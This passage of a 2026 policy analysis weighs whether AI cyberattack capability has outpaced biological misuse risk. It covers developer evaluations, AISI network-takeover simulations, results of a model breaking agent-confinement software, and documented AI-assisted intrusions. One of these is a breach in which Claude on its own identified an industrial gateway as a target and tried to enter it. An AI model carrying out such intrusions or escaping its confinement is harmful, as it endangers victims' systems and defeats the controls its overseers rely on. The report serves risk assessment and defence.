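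Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known browser flaws into attacks, is weaker evidence because OpenAI suspects that the model had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one from 2024 and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new set from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another internal test, Astra broke 10 of 22 targets modelled on the software that confines OpenAI's own agents, while Sol broke one.

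Whether this meets the definition of Critical is partly a matter of judgment, because the definition refers to "many" hardened critical systems and no human intervention. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research, told reporters that Astra could exploit many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step", according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). That is a slightly weaker condition than the one in the definition. Irregular, an outside testing firm, saw Astra succeed against real browsers and phones but never against a fully hardened target. Still, the browser and operating-system attacks worked, which is more direct evidence of the ability than answers to a questionnaire.

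For biology, OpenAI relied on written tests and prediction tasks. Four tests for the High level compare Astra with human experts. In four others, for the Critical level, the model predicts the results of laboratory experiments. OpenAI treats these predictions as a stand-in for designing a pathogen.

| Test | Level | OpenAI's indicative threshold | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | High | 31% | 56% |
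| Repairing published laboratory protocols | High | 54% | 41% |
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | High | 80% | 63%, or 90% if refusals count as correct |
| Repairing unpublished protocols | High | 36% | 48% |
| Packaging of altered gene-therapy viruses | Critical | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Effects of changes to a human protein | Critical | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Entry of bat coronaviruses into cells | Critical | 0.75 | 0.45 |
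| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria | Critical | 9.40 (lower is better) | 12.58 |

Astra passed three of the four tests for High, one of them only because OpenAI counts a refusal as a correct answer. It does this to avoid underestimating a model that refuses questions it could answer. OpenAI also thinks two of the three passed tests may have become too easy to be informative. It concluded that Astra should "precautionarily" count as High, and added that laboratory studies of how much novices gain might eventually change that conclusion.

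Astra missed all four thresholds for Critical. OpenAI chose those thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and calls them preliminary and difficult to set. The change from the previous model, Sol, is more informative than the distance from the thresholds. On the gene-therapy task, Sol scored 0.529 and Astra 0.528. Scores rose from 0.43 to 0.45 on the coronavirus task and from 0.30 to 0.40 on the protein task. Over the same interval, the number of targets broken rose from one to ten, so hacking ability improved much faster than the biological design ability that OpenAI can measure.

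### Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold

Anthropic's policy has no formal capability threshold for cyber, so we cannot use the company's record to confirm that cyber overtook biology. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024, named two key capability thresholds, for CBRN weapons and for autonomous AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explained the policy's logic again and still used a biological example of a capability that would trigger safeguards.

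The system cards fit this reading. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* included both hacking and biological tests in its chapter on the scaling policy, but its table of contents lists tests for ruling out the next safety level, ASL-4, only under biology. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8 System Card* listed chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and high-stakes misalignment as the subjects of the policy's evaluations, and reported cyber separately. The card appeared two days after version 3.3 of the policy took effect, so it reflects nearly current rules.

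Anthropic nonetheless restricts the use of its models for hacking. In mid-2026 it released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk tasks in both biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is limited to a small number of trusted partners, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*. A company can therefore treat cyber capabilities as dangerous enough to withhold from the public without announcing that a model has reached a cyber level, so a count of announcements would miss such restrictions.

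In version 3.3, effective on 26 May 2026, Anthropic also revised CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, "to better track the threat model of concern". The September finding that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2 therefore used a different version of the CB-2 threshold from findings made before that date. In substance, it agrees with OpenAI's judgment of Astra. Both developers judged that their models were close enough to helping with known weapons to require safeguards, but could not yet help with new ones.

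### Why the levels do not form a common scale

OpenAI's High level in biology is based on what a person gains from the model, so a model can reach it as a tutor without carrying out any step of an attack. The Critical level in cyber is based on what the model can do alone. A model that made every professional hacker ten times as productive might never reach it if it still needed a hacker at the keyboard. Neither level can be converted into the other, which is easy to miss because OpenAI uses the same level names in both fields.

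OpenAI's levels also represent different distances from a catastrophe in cyber and in biology. A rating of Critical in cyber and High in biology doesn't necessarily mean that biology is one step behind, because the High level already covers help with known pathogens, and a known pathogen can start an epidemic. Someone who could get the materials and do the laboratory work could therefore carry out a catastrophic biological attack before any model reached Critical. OpenAI's levels don't measure how many such people there are.

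OpenAI also associates different harms with the two Critical levels. For biology, its framework refers to millions of deaths, with few safeguards available to society. For cyber, it refers to a "catastrophe from unilateral actors" who hack military or industrial systems, and gives no number of deaths. Cyber reaching the level first is therefore no reason to think it is the more severe danger.

The ratings also differ in their standard of proof. OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent High in biology because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level, and Anthropic protected Opus 4 for much the same reason. Astra's Critical level was also precautionary when it was set on 7 August, but it became a positive finding within a month. One reason for the difference is that hacking is far easier to test. A specialist can let a model attack a browser on an isolated machine and see whether the attack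 works, whereas nobody can let a novice make a dangerous pathogen to find out whether a model helped. If one model were as dangerous in cyber as another was in biology, the developer would probably confirm the cyber ability first. This makes cyber look somewhat further ahead than it is. The precautionary ratings have the opposite effect, because developers gave them for biology before anyone had confirmed the ability.

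After these corrections, the record still supports part of the claim about imminence. OpenAI defined its levels for both fields in the same document, before any model had reached them, so, unlike at Anthropic, the order in which models later reached them was not fixed in advance. OpenAI has observed a model break into well-defended software by itself. It has no comparable demonstration in biology, and its newest model made little progress on most of the biological design tasks. This is good evidence that the ability to attack is more mature in cyber than in biology, but weak evidence about when a catastrophe would happen, which also depends on who wants to attack, what they can reach and how far the damage spreads.

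The risk also depends on access to the model. OpenAI's cyber evaluations tested what Astra can do, but the public version refuses many of the requests used in those tests. The commentary that found the High level vague also considered both biological and cyber misuse "relatively low-stakes" when a developer offers a model only through its own servers, because small abuses would probably come to light before large ones and the developer could then withdraw the model. That argument fails for an open-weight model of similar ability. OpenAI warned in June 2025 that not all organizations would take the same precautions in biology, and in December that cyber misuse might be possible with any frontier model in the industry.

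## Who said in 2026 that cyber came first, and who disagreed

Almost nobody who spoke publicly about AI misuse in 2026 compared cyberattack and biological attack by the same measure. In January, Amodei put biology first when ranking the two dangers by severity and by how far defenders can hope to contain them. In June he wrote that cyber risks had arrived before biological ones, which doesn't contradict his earlier ranking because it concerns timing. Many of the year's other apparent disagreements also come from using different measures.

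### Amodei's essays of January and June

In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei compared powerful AI to a hypothetical country of 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, that appears in about 2027. He thought such AI could be one or two years away, or considerably further. He then listed five things a national security adviser should worry about. The risk that the country itself is hostile is listed first, and misuse for destruction, for instance by terrorists who put some of these geniuses to work, is second.

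Amodei worried more about biology than hacking as a way to cause destruction, because cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people and cyber defenders have some hope of keeping up with attackers. Neither reason is about which risk would come first. He also wrote near the start of the essay that nothing in it was "intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood", and the thought experiment is about a system that did not exist yet.

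By June, Amodei was writing about an existing model, Claude Mythos Preview. He wrote that biological risks may soon follow the cyber ones, and that serious risks from AI systems acting on their own may not be far behind. He was ordering these risks by when they might arrive. In a footnote on severe biological risks, he kept his January ranking of the risks by severity.

The two essays don't conflict, because Amodei didn't predict in January that a biological attack would come sooner, or claim in June that a cyberattack would be worse. In June he compared current models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which can kill many people if designed or operated badly. He reserved the comparison with nuclear materials, and the phrase "a threat to humanity", for more powerful systems that might come later.

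His June statement is weaker than the claim that a cyber catastrophe will come first. He was describing risks that a model's abilities had created, and no catastrophic attack had taken place. He also did not say how long biological risks would take to follow. If the gap is only a few months, the order hardly matters for legislation, because he says Congress can take several years to act. His proposed law is consistent with this, since it would let the government block a model that failed on either danger.

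Amodei has a large interest in how people answer this question, because his company sells the models and a warning about Mythos also advertises what Mythos can do. Anthropic released a legislative proposal on testing with the June essay and promised substantial money to support it. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, calls this kind of behavior regulatory capture. In a broadcast that OPB transcribed, the reporter Amrith Ramkumar summarized the charge as being that companies like Anthropic make gloomy claims to hype their models and raise money. Ramkumar's counterexample was Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned that September and so had nothing to gain from the regulations.

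The charge may explain why Amodei warns so often, but it doesn't explain well how he ranked the dangers. A developer that wanted tighter rules could cite either danger to argue for them, and biology would probably frighten legislators more because its death tolls are higher.

### The "limited window" letter

On 27 August, OpenAI published an open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, which opens with "We have a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses." The signatories expected AI-enabled attacks to become far more widespread and sophisticated "in the coming months" as models around the world improved. They said hospitals, water treatment plants and the infrastructure that runs the internet were at risk, partly because old bugs, weak passwords and unpatched software had piled up for years.

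The letter does not compare cyberattacks with biological misuse. It also gives no probability and no minimum size of attack, so its forecast of more widespread attacks could come true without any catastrophe under the definitions in use. For example, a thousand hospitals could each suffer a moderately expensive break-in. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that organizations "now only have months to prepare", which is a stronger claim than the letter's. The signatories expected attacks to increase within months, but they gave no date after which it would be too late to prepare.

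They also thought that AI was already helping defenders repair old weaknesses, and that a quick, determined effort could produce lasting improvements in security. Someone could therefore sign the letter while believing that a pandemic would be worse, or even more likely, if they thought that money spent on network security would achieve more.

More than 100 organizations signed the letter. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026) describes them as technology companies, banks, insurers and security vendors, and The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026) names the security firm CrowdStrike and the card companies Visa and Mastercard among them. Many of these firms sell what they recommend in the letter. The signatories advise organizations to use cheaper AI models for broad coverage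 and the most advanced ones for the hardest problems, and they ask governments to pay for defense where essential services cannot.

The banks and card companies have a different stake, because they would lose money in an attack. Their signatures are somewhat better evidence that the worry was sincere, but not that they had special knowledge of the timing.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a general warning in an interview the following week, just before OpenAI released Astra. He did not single out cyber or rank it against biological misuse. According to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren*, he called for caution because models were becoming superhuman in many of their capabilities and "we are just sailing in unknown waters". He expected progress on alignment and safety to set the pace of his company's releases from then on. He also said that he didn't want to "go too doomer", and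 that so far things had gone better than people had expected.

### The executive order of 2 June

Governments can also rank dangers by choosing which to act on. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Section 3(a) sets up a classified process for measuring "the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models" and setting the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The definition includes no other capability, and the order never mentions biology.

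Developers of a covered model can voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The government can then help choose those partners. Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design this arrangement. The order says it does not authorize mandatory licensing, and its opening section rejects "overly burdensome regulation".

The remaining provisions are also about hacking. Within 30 days, the Treasury was to form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies would coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. Other agencies were to strengthen defenses on federal and military networks. Trump told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but gave no similar instruction about people who use it to make a pathogen.

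*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a one-page summary from the House Republican Policy Committee, attributes the focus on cyber to what models can already do. It describes models that can find unknown vulnerabilities by themselves, write working exploits and carry out complex operations "with minimal human input". These capabilities are a reason to act on cyber soon, but they don't imply that biology is less dangerous.

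The order is also weaker evidence of a ranking than its definition suggests, because covered models are useful to defenders as well as dangerous. It directs the homeland security secretary to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to such models where appropriate. To decide which models to share, the government would need to test how well they find software flaws, even if its officials feared a pandemic more. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order mainly as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and protect infrastructure.

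Politics may also have narrowed the order's definition to cyber. Trump had withdrawn an earlier version of the order amid concerns that it could harm American competitiveness, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Lawfare notes that the signed text is nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May, so the administration had probably settled on the cyber-only definition by then. Developers have less work to do if they test for one danger instead of four, and an administration wary of regulation might have preferred the narrower definition for that reason alone.

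Some specialists objected to the definition on the day of the signing. Rosen and O'Brien collected responses from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*. Theo Bearman, a researcher there, called the focus on cyber "understandable" but wanted designation to also depend on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, and on the ability to speed up AI research. He warned that the government might otherwise not see other dangers before they materialized. His colleague Joe O'Brien listed biosecurity threats among "near-future AI risks" and mentioned cyber threats separately, which suggests he accepted the order's timing.

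Bearman's gap matters most for models built specifically for biology. Such a model could be very good at designing viruses but useless at finding software flaws, in which case the order would never cover it. The largest general-purpose models have tended to improve at both hacking and biology, so a cyber test would probably catch most of them, and the order doesn't stop officials from running biological tests once they have access. The institute also had a stake in the order, which it credited with advancing several of its own recommendations.

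### The people who fear a pathogen most

Axios reported in July that almost all AI leaders, when reporters ask them in private which AI risk worries them most, name a killer pathogen that spreads too silently, widely and quickly for anyone to stop. The article, *AI titans' biggest private fear*, also cited the Delphi study's 12% figure.

The question was about worry, which combines how likely an event is with how terrible it would be. The answers appear to reflect how terrible it would be, so they don't contradict the cyber-first view, despite seeming to. The article includes the sentence "This isn't a likely scenario." It describes biological ability as something that models are still gaining, much as they have already learned to find weak points in computer systems.

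The anonymous answers are also hard to weigh because Axios didn't report how many people it asked, and colleagues who read the same papers and attend the same meetings may be repeating each other. But several of the leaders have taken a similar position under their own names. In June, Altman, Amodei and three other AI executives signed an open letter asking for more safeguards against AI-derived bioweapons. OpenAI and Anthropic then signed the cyber letter in August, so neither letter is evidence that its signatories had dropped the other concern.

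These executives also have a commercial stake in the fear of pathogens, because it strengthens the case against open-weight models, which compete with the models that OpenAI and Anthropic keep on their own servers. But fear of hacking would strengthen that case about equally well, so this interest doesn't explain why they chose biology.

Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden administration's response to Covid-19, told Axios that turning a virus into something much more harmful takes only "a very small tweak" from the techniques that scientists use to make gene therapies. He did not say how soon this might happen. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) adds that Jha has since founded a company that aims to detect biological threats, and that experts hotly debate how large the risk is. The article covers laboratory accidents as well as deliberate attacks.

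Developers did report attempts at biological misuse that September. Anthropic had blocked a request for help with a proposal to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus progressively more harmful, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), an Associated Press story. The company acknowledged that such research could also help develop better vaccines. Google reported that someone had tried to use its AI to draft a complete technical guide to synthesizing weaponized biological agents. These cases are evidence that some people want this kind of help, but they don't show that anyone who got it could have made a weapon. The developers could also report only the attempts they noticed.

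### Skeptics of the doomsday scenarios

Other specialists rejected the debate's premise of catastrophic AI risk. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne, told the Associated Press that the arguments for AI doomsday "don't really hold water". He called them science fiction that appeals to a childish style of thinking and helps AI companies recruit. SentinelOne sells protection against ordinary hackers, so he has some reason to keep attention on them. But he also sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, and criticizing the industry he advises is probably against his own interests.

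His argument was about the end of humanity, a much higher threshold than a cyberattack would have to meet to count as a catastrophe. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed 60 people would not contradict it. The Los Angeles Times story does not report what he thinks about an event of that size, or about a biological attack by a small group.

Sauvik Das, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on AI and cybersecurity, had similar doubts about extinction. He told ABC News, in *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026), that the media hype about existential risk was out of proportion to its likelihood. He argued mainly that shortages of computing power and good data limit how far models can improve themselves. That argument is reasonable against the risk of a runaway machine but weak against the risk of misuse, because criminals can use the models that already exist.

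Das acknowledged this in the same interview, which The Pulse of NH carried under the same title. He described a "more plausible" route to wide-scale destruction, in which a malevolent person gets instructions from an AI for a biological agent or another weapon and then releases it. Although Das is a cybersecurity specialist, he chose biology as his example of mass harm. But he was comparing it with rogue AI, not with hacking, so his remark doesn't settle which kind of misuse would come first.

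Daniel Schiff of Purdue University, another academic in the story, thought cyberattacks might prove small or catastrophic. Either way, he said, "we have a very serious reality of cybersecurity incidents". Few people on either side would dispute that, and it is the best-supported reason for putting cyber first, but it applies to incidents of ordinary size.

Practitioners who spoke to ITPro that autumn for *AI risk decoded* were more dismissive of the biological risk. Mark Molyneux, a technology chief at the data-protection company Commvault, said that people who fear AI agents making biological weapons overlook the physical barriers between giving an instruction and carrying it out. He called the faster discovery of software flaws "a genuine security concern", since attackers might use a flaw before companies had fixed it. His argument applies well to an AI system acting alone, but less well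 to a trained person who already has a laboratory and uses the AI for advice. Fear of cyberattacks also increases demand for Commvault's products.

Daryl Flack, a partner at Avella Security, warned in the same article against "confusing demonstrations under controlled conditions" with evidence that AI systems are about to operate at scale beyond human control. He was talking about swarms of agents, but his warning also applies to the claim that cyber came first, which relies heavily on developers' own tests. Daniel Card, a consultant at Xservus, blamed carelessness, which he said leads to security incidents with or without language models.

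People had added reason that September to suspect companies of exaggerating, because both Anthropic and OpenAI expected to sell shares to the public. When an Anthropic safety researcher put the odds of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, many people read his post as either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Anthropic's offering could value the company at $2 trillion. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, called such percentages "absolutely unscientific" in an AFP story that Prothom Alo published as *Doomsday tech*.

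Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has warned about AI for years, accepted the extinction scenarios but said they did not concern current systems. He thought human misuse was the greater risk for the next year or two, and gave the example of an AI-enabled terror attack, without saying whether it would be cyber or biological.

### The positions sorted by what they rank

| What is ranked | Who and when | Position | Interest in the answer |
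|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Amodei, June | Cyber risks are here; biological risks may soon follow | Sells AI models; his company funds a campaign for testing rules |
| Timing | Signatories of OpenAI's letter, August | Far more AI-enabled cyberattacks within months; no view on biology | Many sell AI or security products; others would bear the losses |
| Timing | Schiff, in The Pulse of NH, September | Serious cyber incidents are already happening | Academic specialist in AI ethics |
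| Timing | Russell, in Prothom Alo, September | Misuse before rogue AI; cyber and biology unranked | Prominent advocate of AI safety |
| Timing and tractability | Trump's order, in the White House text, June | Covers models by cyber capability alone | Wants to protect networks without burdening industry |
| Severity | Amodei, January | Biology, because cyberattacks are less likely to kill | As above |
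| Severity | AI leaders, in Axios, July | A fast-spreading pathogen is the worst fear | Many compete with open-weight models |
| Severity | Jha, in Axios, August | A small change could make a virus far more harmful | Founded a company that detects biological threats |
| Tractability | Amodei, January | Cyber defense may keep up with attack | As above |
| Tractability | Signatories of OpenAI's letter, August | Quick action can bring lasting gains in cyber defense | As above |
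| None of these | Das, in The Pulse of NH, September | Biological misuse is more plausible than rogue AI | Academic specialist in AI and cybersecurity |
| None of these | Guerrero-Saade, in the Los Angeles Times, September | Doomsday arguments do not hold up | Works for a security firm; advises OpenAI |

Nobody in the table expects a biological catastrophe before a cyber one or calls cyberattack the graver danger. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the sources overlap. Three of the rows are Amodei's, his company, Anthropic, signed the August letter, and the AI leaders who spoke to Axios may well include him. Much of the public evidence that models can now hack also comes from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own tests, so people who cite those tests are not independently confirming the companies' view.

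## From AI hacking skill to a catastrophic cyberattack

Independent testers have now checked some of what developers report about their models' hacking ability, and investigators have documented attacks in which people used AI. To cause a catastrophe, attackers would generally have to complete five stages. They would have to find a software flaw, gain entry to a network, and move through it to the computers that matter. They would then have to disrupt something people depend on, such as a water supply or a payment system, and do so in many places at once, so that repair crews and substitutes couldn't keep up. Some attacks could skip a stage. A stolen password can replace the need for a software flaw, and an attack on one large hospital might be enough to pass SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries.

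There is good evidence that AI can do much of the work in the first three stages, and little evidence about disruption or simultaneous attacks.

### Finding flaws and gaining entry

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

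People who misuse AI are also looking for new flaws. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a group of Chinese-speaking operators whose AI agents examined security products and network equipment around the clock. One automated search found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. The group also confirmed several flaws in a major security product by testing them in its own laboratory.

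But attackers often don't need a new flaw to get in. Most of the break-ins that Anthropic traced to one criminal collective began with stolen login details, and no operation in the September report depended on a technique new to defenders. OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra is based on its ability to break into hardened software through unknown flaws, which is not the method attackers have relied on most. That ability would matter more against well-defended targets, where known flaws and stolen passwords are less likely to work.

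Independent tests provide little evidence of how well AI models can break into a network, because AISI's simulated attacks have mostly started with the model already inside. Real operations give a rough idea of the success rate. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist used Claude against European political parties, media and think tanks, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets by Anthropic's count.

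### How fast the skill is growing

AISI also estimates the length of cyber tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length models could handle was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. The revision raises the implied yearly growth in task length from a factor of 2.8 to almost 6.

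Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. AISI wrote in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that it could not yet tell whether this was an isolated jump or a new, faster trend. Its test was also running out of difficult tasks, since only six took an expert eight hours or more and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest, so some of the task times may be wrong.

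The 4.7-month estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that another group, Lyptus Research, tested models with ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. A doubling time of roughly half a year or less is fairly credible for self-contained tasks. AISI cautions that these measurements don't show how well the models would do against defended real-world systems.

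Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks. AISI later tested two newer ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found a narrower gap. If the gap stays this small, a developer's restrictions on a closed model may hold attackers back for less than a year.

### Moving through a network

To test longer attacks, AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the takeover, finishing 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts.

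With only ten attempts each, the difference between three and six completed attacks could easily be chance. Even if it is real, it requires only a small improvement at each step, because small gains in reliability compound over a long attack. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that succeeded at 96.3% of them would finish three times in ten, and one that succeeded at 98.4% would finish six times in ten.

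The Last Ones was an easy target because it had no active defenders, lacked security tools that real networks often have, and did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which an attacker had already gained access.

In December, the institute published results from a much harder simulation, Zero Energy. The simulated network had stronger security, and its designers had not deliberately left a way to take it over. GPT-6 Astra and a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Mathur reports 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

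Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists important limits on these results. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. Automated protection was running on the network, but no security team, human or AI, was there to respond to an intrusion. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization or evade a capable security team. But he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, which matters more for misuse, but it expects that a person steering the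 model could improve the results.

### Attacks in which people used AI

The Japan Times (2025) reported in August that a hacker had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to steal data from government, health care and emergency services organizations and demand payment. In November, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it had detected in mid-September and attributed with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group, according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic also estimated how much of the work AI had done, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

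A breach of Mexican government agencies began in December 2025. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reported that the Israeli security startup Gambit Security attributed the theft to an unknown Claude user, while Live Science described the attackers as a small group. The fourth operation in the table is the Chinese-speaking group's campaign from Anthropic's September report. Anthropic thinks the operators probably live in Hunan province and identified two of them as undergraduates.

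| Operation | Targets | What AI did | Reported harm | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, mid-2025 | At least 17 organizations | Helped one hacker steal data | Exposure of health and financial records; ransom demands of $75,000 to $500,000 | The Japan Times |
| State espionage, September 2025 | About 30, of which a small number were breached | 80% to 90% of the work | Intrusions at the breached organizations | Cybersecurity Dive |
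| Mexican government, December 2025 to February 2026 | Nine agencies | Found flaws, wrote attack code and automated the theft | Theft of 150 gigabytes, including tax and voter records | Live Science; Claims Journal |
| Espionage from Hunan, reported September 2026 | About 50 organizations | Searched for flaws and mapped targets, partly unattended | Theft of student and citizen records | Anthropic |

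None of these operations caused mass casualties. The reported harms are theft, extortion and loss of privacy, which can be serious for the victims but fall far short of the death tolls used to define catastrophe.

Some of these attacks were also smaller than they sound. The data stolen in Mexico included documents related to 195 million taxpayer records, which can't be a count of living victims because Mexico has only about 130 million people. The Hunan group used AI to scout targets around the world but concentrated its hands-on break-ins on victims in China.

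High autonomy doesn't imply great harm either. Anthropic treats the two as separate and notes that a human directed every step in several of the most serious compromises it found. The estimate that AI did 80% to 90% of the work in the 2025 espionage campaign mainly measures how much labor the attackers saved. People still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

The evidence is uneven, because much of it comes from Anthropic, which sees only the misuse of its own models. The company selected its most notable cases for the September report, so they probably exaggerate typical misuse. But none of the cyber operations involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, so the cases probably understate what an attacker could do with the best AI. The Mexican case is better supported, because Gambit recovered the attackers' materials and the industrial security company Dragos examined part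 of them.

### Whether attackers' use of AI is still incremental

On 17 July 2025, about fifty experts from industry, government and academia met in Washington to discuss AI and cyber risk. They broadly agreed that attackers' adoption of AI had so far been "incremental, not transformative", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026). Criminals and state-backed groups still relied on phishing, stolen credentials and known flaws because these methods worked. One participant argued that criminals were making plenty of money without AI and had no reason to build new tools.

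The federation published this finding in January 2026, but the experts met before anyone had disclosed the operations in the table. Those operations contradict the prediction that attackers would see no reason to adopt AI. Many attackers adopted it because it let a few people do work that had required a team. In one case in Anthropic's September report, a criminal went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

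Attackers are also using AI for harder parts of an operation. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 67.3% had used AI to prepare attacks, for instance by writing malware, and only 6.5% had used it to move through a network they had entered. But the share of users Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Anthropic devised the rating and included only accounts with enough detail to assess. A change in the kinds of misuse it detected could also have raised the share.

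The experts' description of the methods has held up much better. Anthropic described the attacks in its September report as familiar, and Dragos found that the Mexican attackers had relied on well-documented techniques, which AI let them use much faster. "Incremental" also still describes the harm, because none of the disclosed attacks did a new kind of damage. Anthropic's explanation is that AI lowers the cost of an attack but leaves the possible payoff largely unchanged. The finding is therefore still accurate about what attackers have achieved, although it is out of date on how they work.

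Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) is more alarming. It concludes that a leading model can now carry out a complete attack on a real network without help, though the consultancy has a business interest in cyber defense. It also mentions reports that suspected Chinese actors used autonomous tools against several government organizations in an Asian country in August 2026. But it counts an attack as complete once the attacker controls the network, which is only the third of the five stages, so the claim could be correct even if AI cannot cause a large outage.

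### Disrupting industrial systems

Power stations and water plants use operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. AISI's Cooling Tower simulates such a site. Mythos Preview failed to complete the simulation in April 2026, but it got stuck in the ordinary office network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. By May, the later version had completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. Like The Last Ones, Cooling Tower had no defenders.

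In the Mexican breach, the attackers entered the office network of a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area and asked Claude to explore it. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, Claude recognized on its own that one server was a gateway to the industrial systems and identified it as a valuable target. Claude then tried to get into the server and failed. Dragos found no sign that the attackers had reached the industrial equipment.

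The attackers had shown no earlier interest in industrial systems and no real knowledge of them. AI can therefore direct an ordinary thief toward a water supply he wasn't looking for within hours. But Dragos concluded that current models offer no new way to attack industrial equipment, and it has not seen real attackers use autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure in the way some public warnings describe. This judgment is more credible because Dragos sells protection for industrial systems and would benefit from more alarm.

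After getting into the control system, the attackers would still have had to make the equipment do something harmful to cut off the water, and the staff might have been able to run the equipment by hand. A simulation can test the break-in much more easily than the response of a real plant and its staff.

Industrial systems matter most when catastrophe is defined by a number of deaths. A cyberattack would probably have to disrupt power, water or medical care for a long time to kill thousands of people, whereas stopping payments or cloud services could do enough damage to pass a financial threshold. The lack of any successful AI-assisted attack on industrial equipment is therefore better evidence against a deadly cyber catastrophe than against an expensive one.

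### Many places at once

AI helps small groups attack many victims quickly. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. Other attackers broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. A separate breach of this kind reached thousands of customers.

Computing costs would not prevent a larger campaign. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, so a thousand runs would cost about $168,000. An attacker would still need access to a thousand networks and a model without working safeguards. The median run also took more than 15 hours, and some victims would probably notice during that time and warn others.

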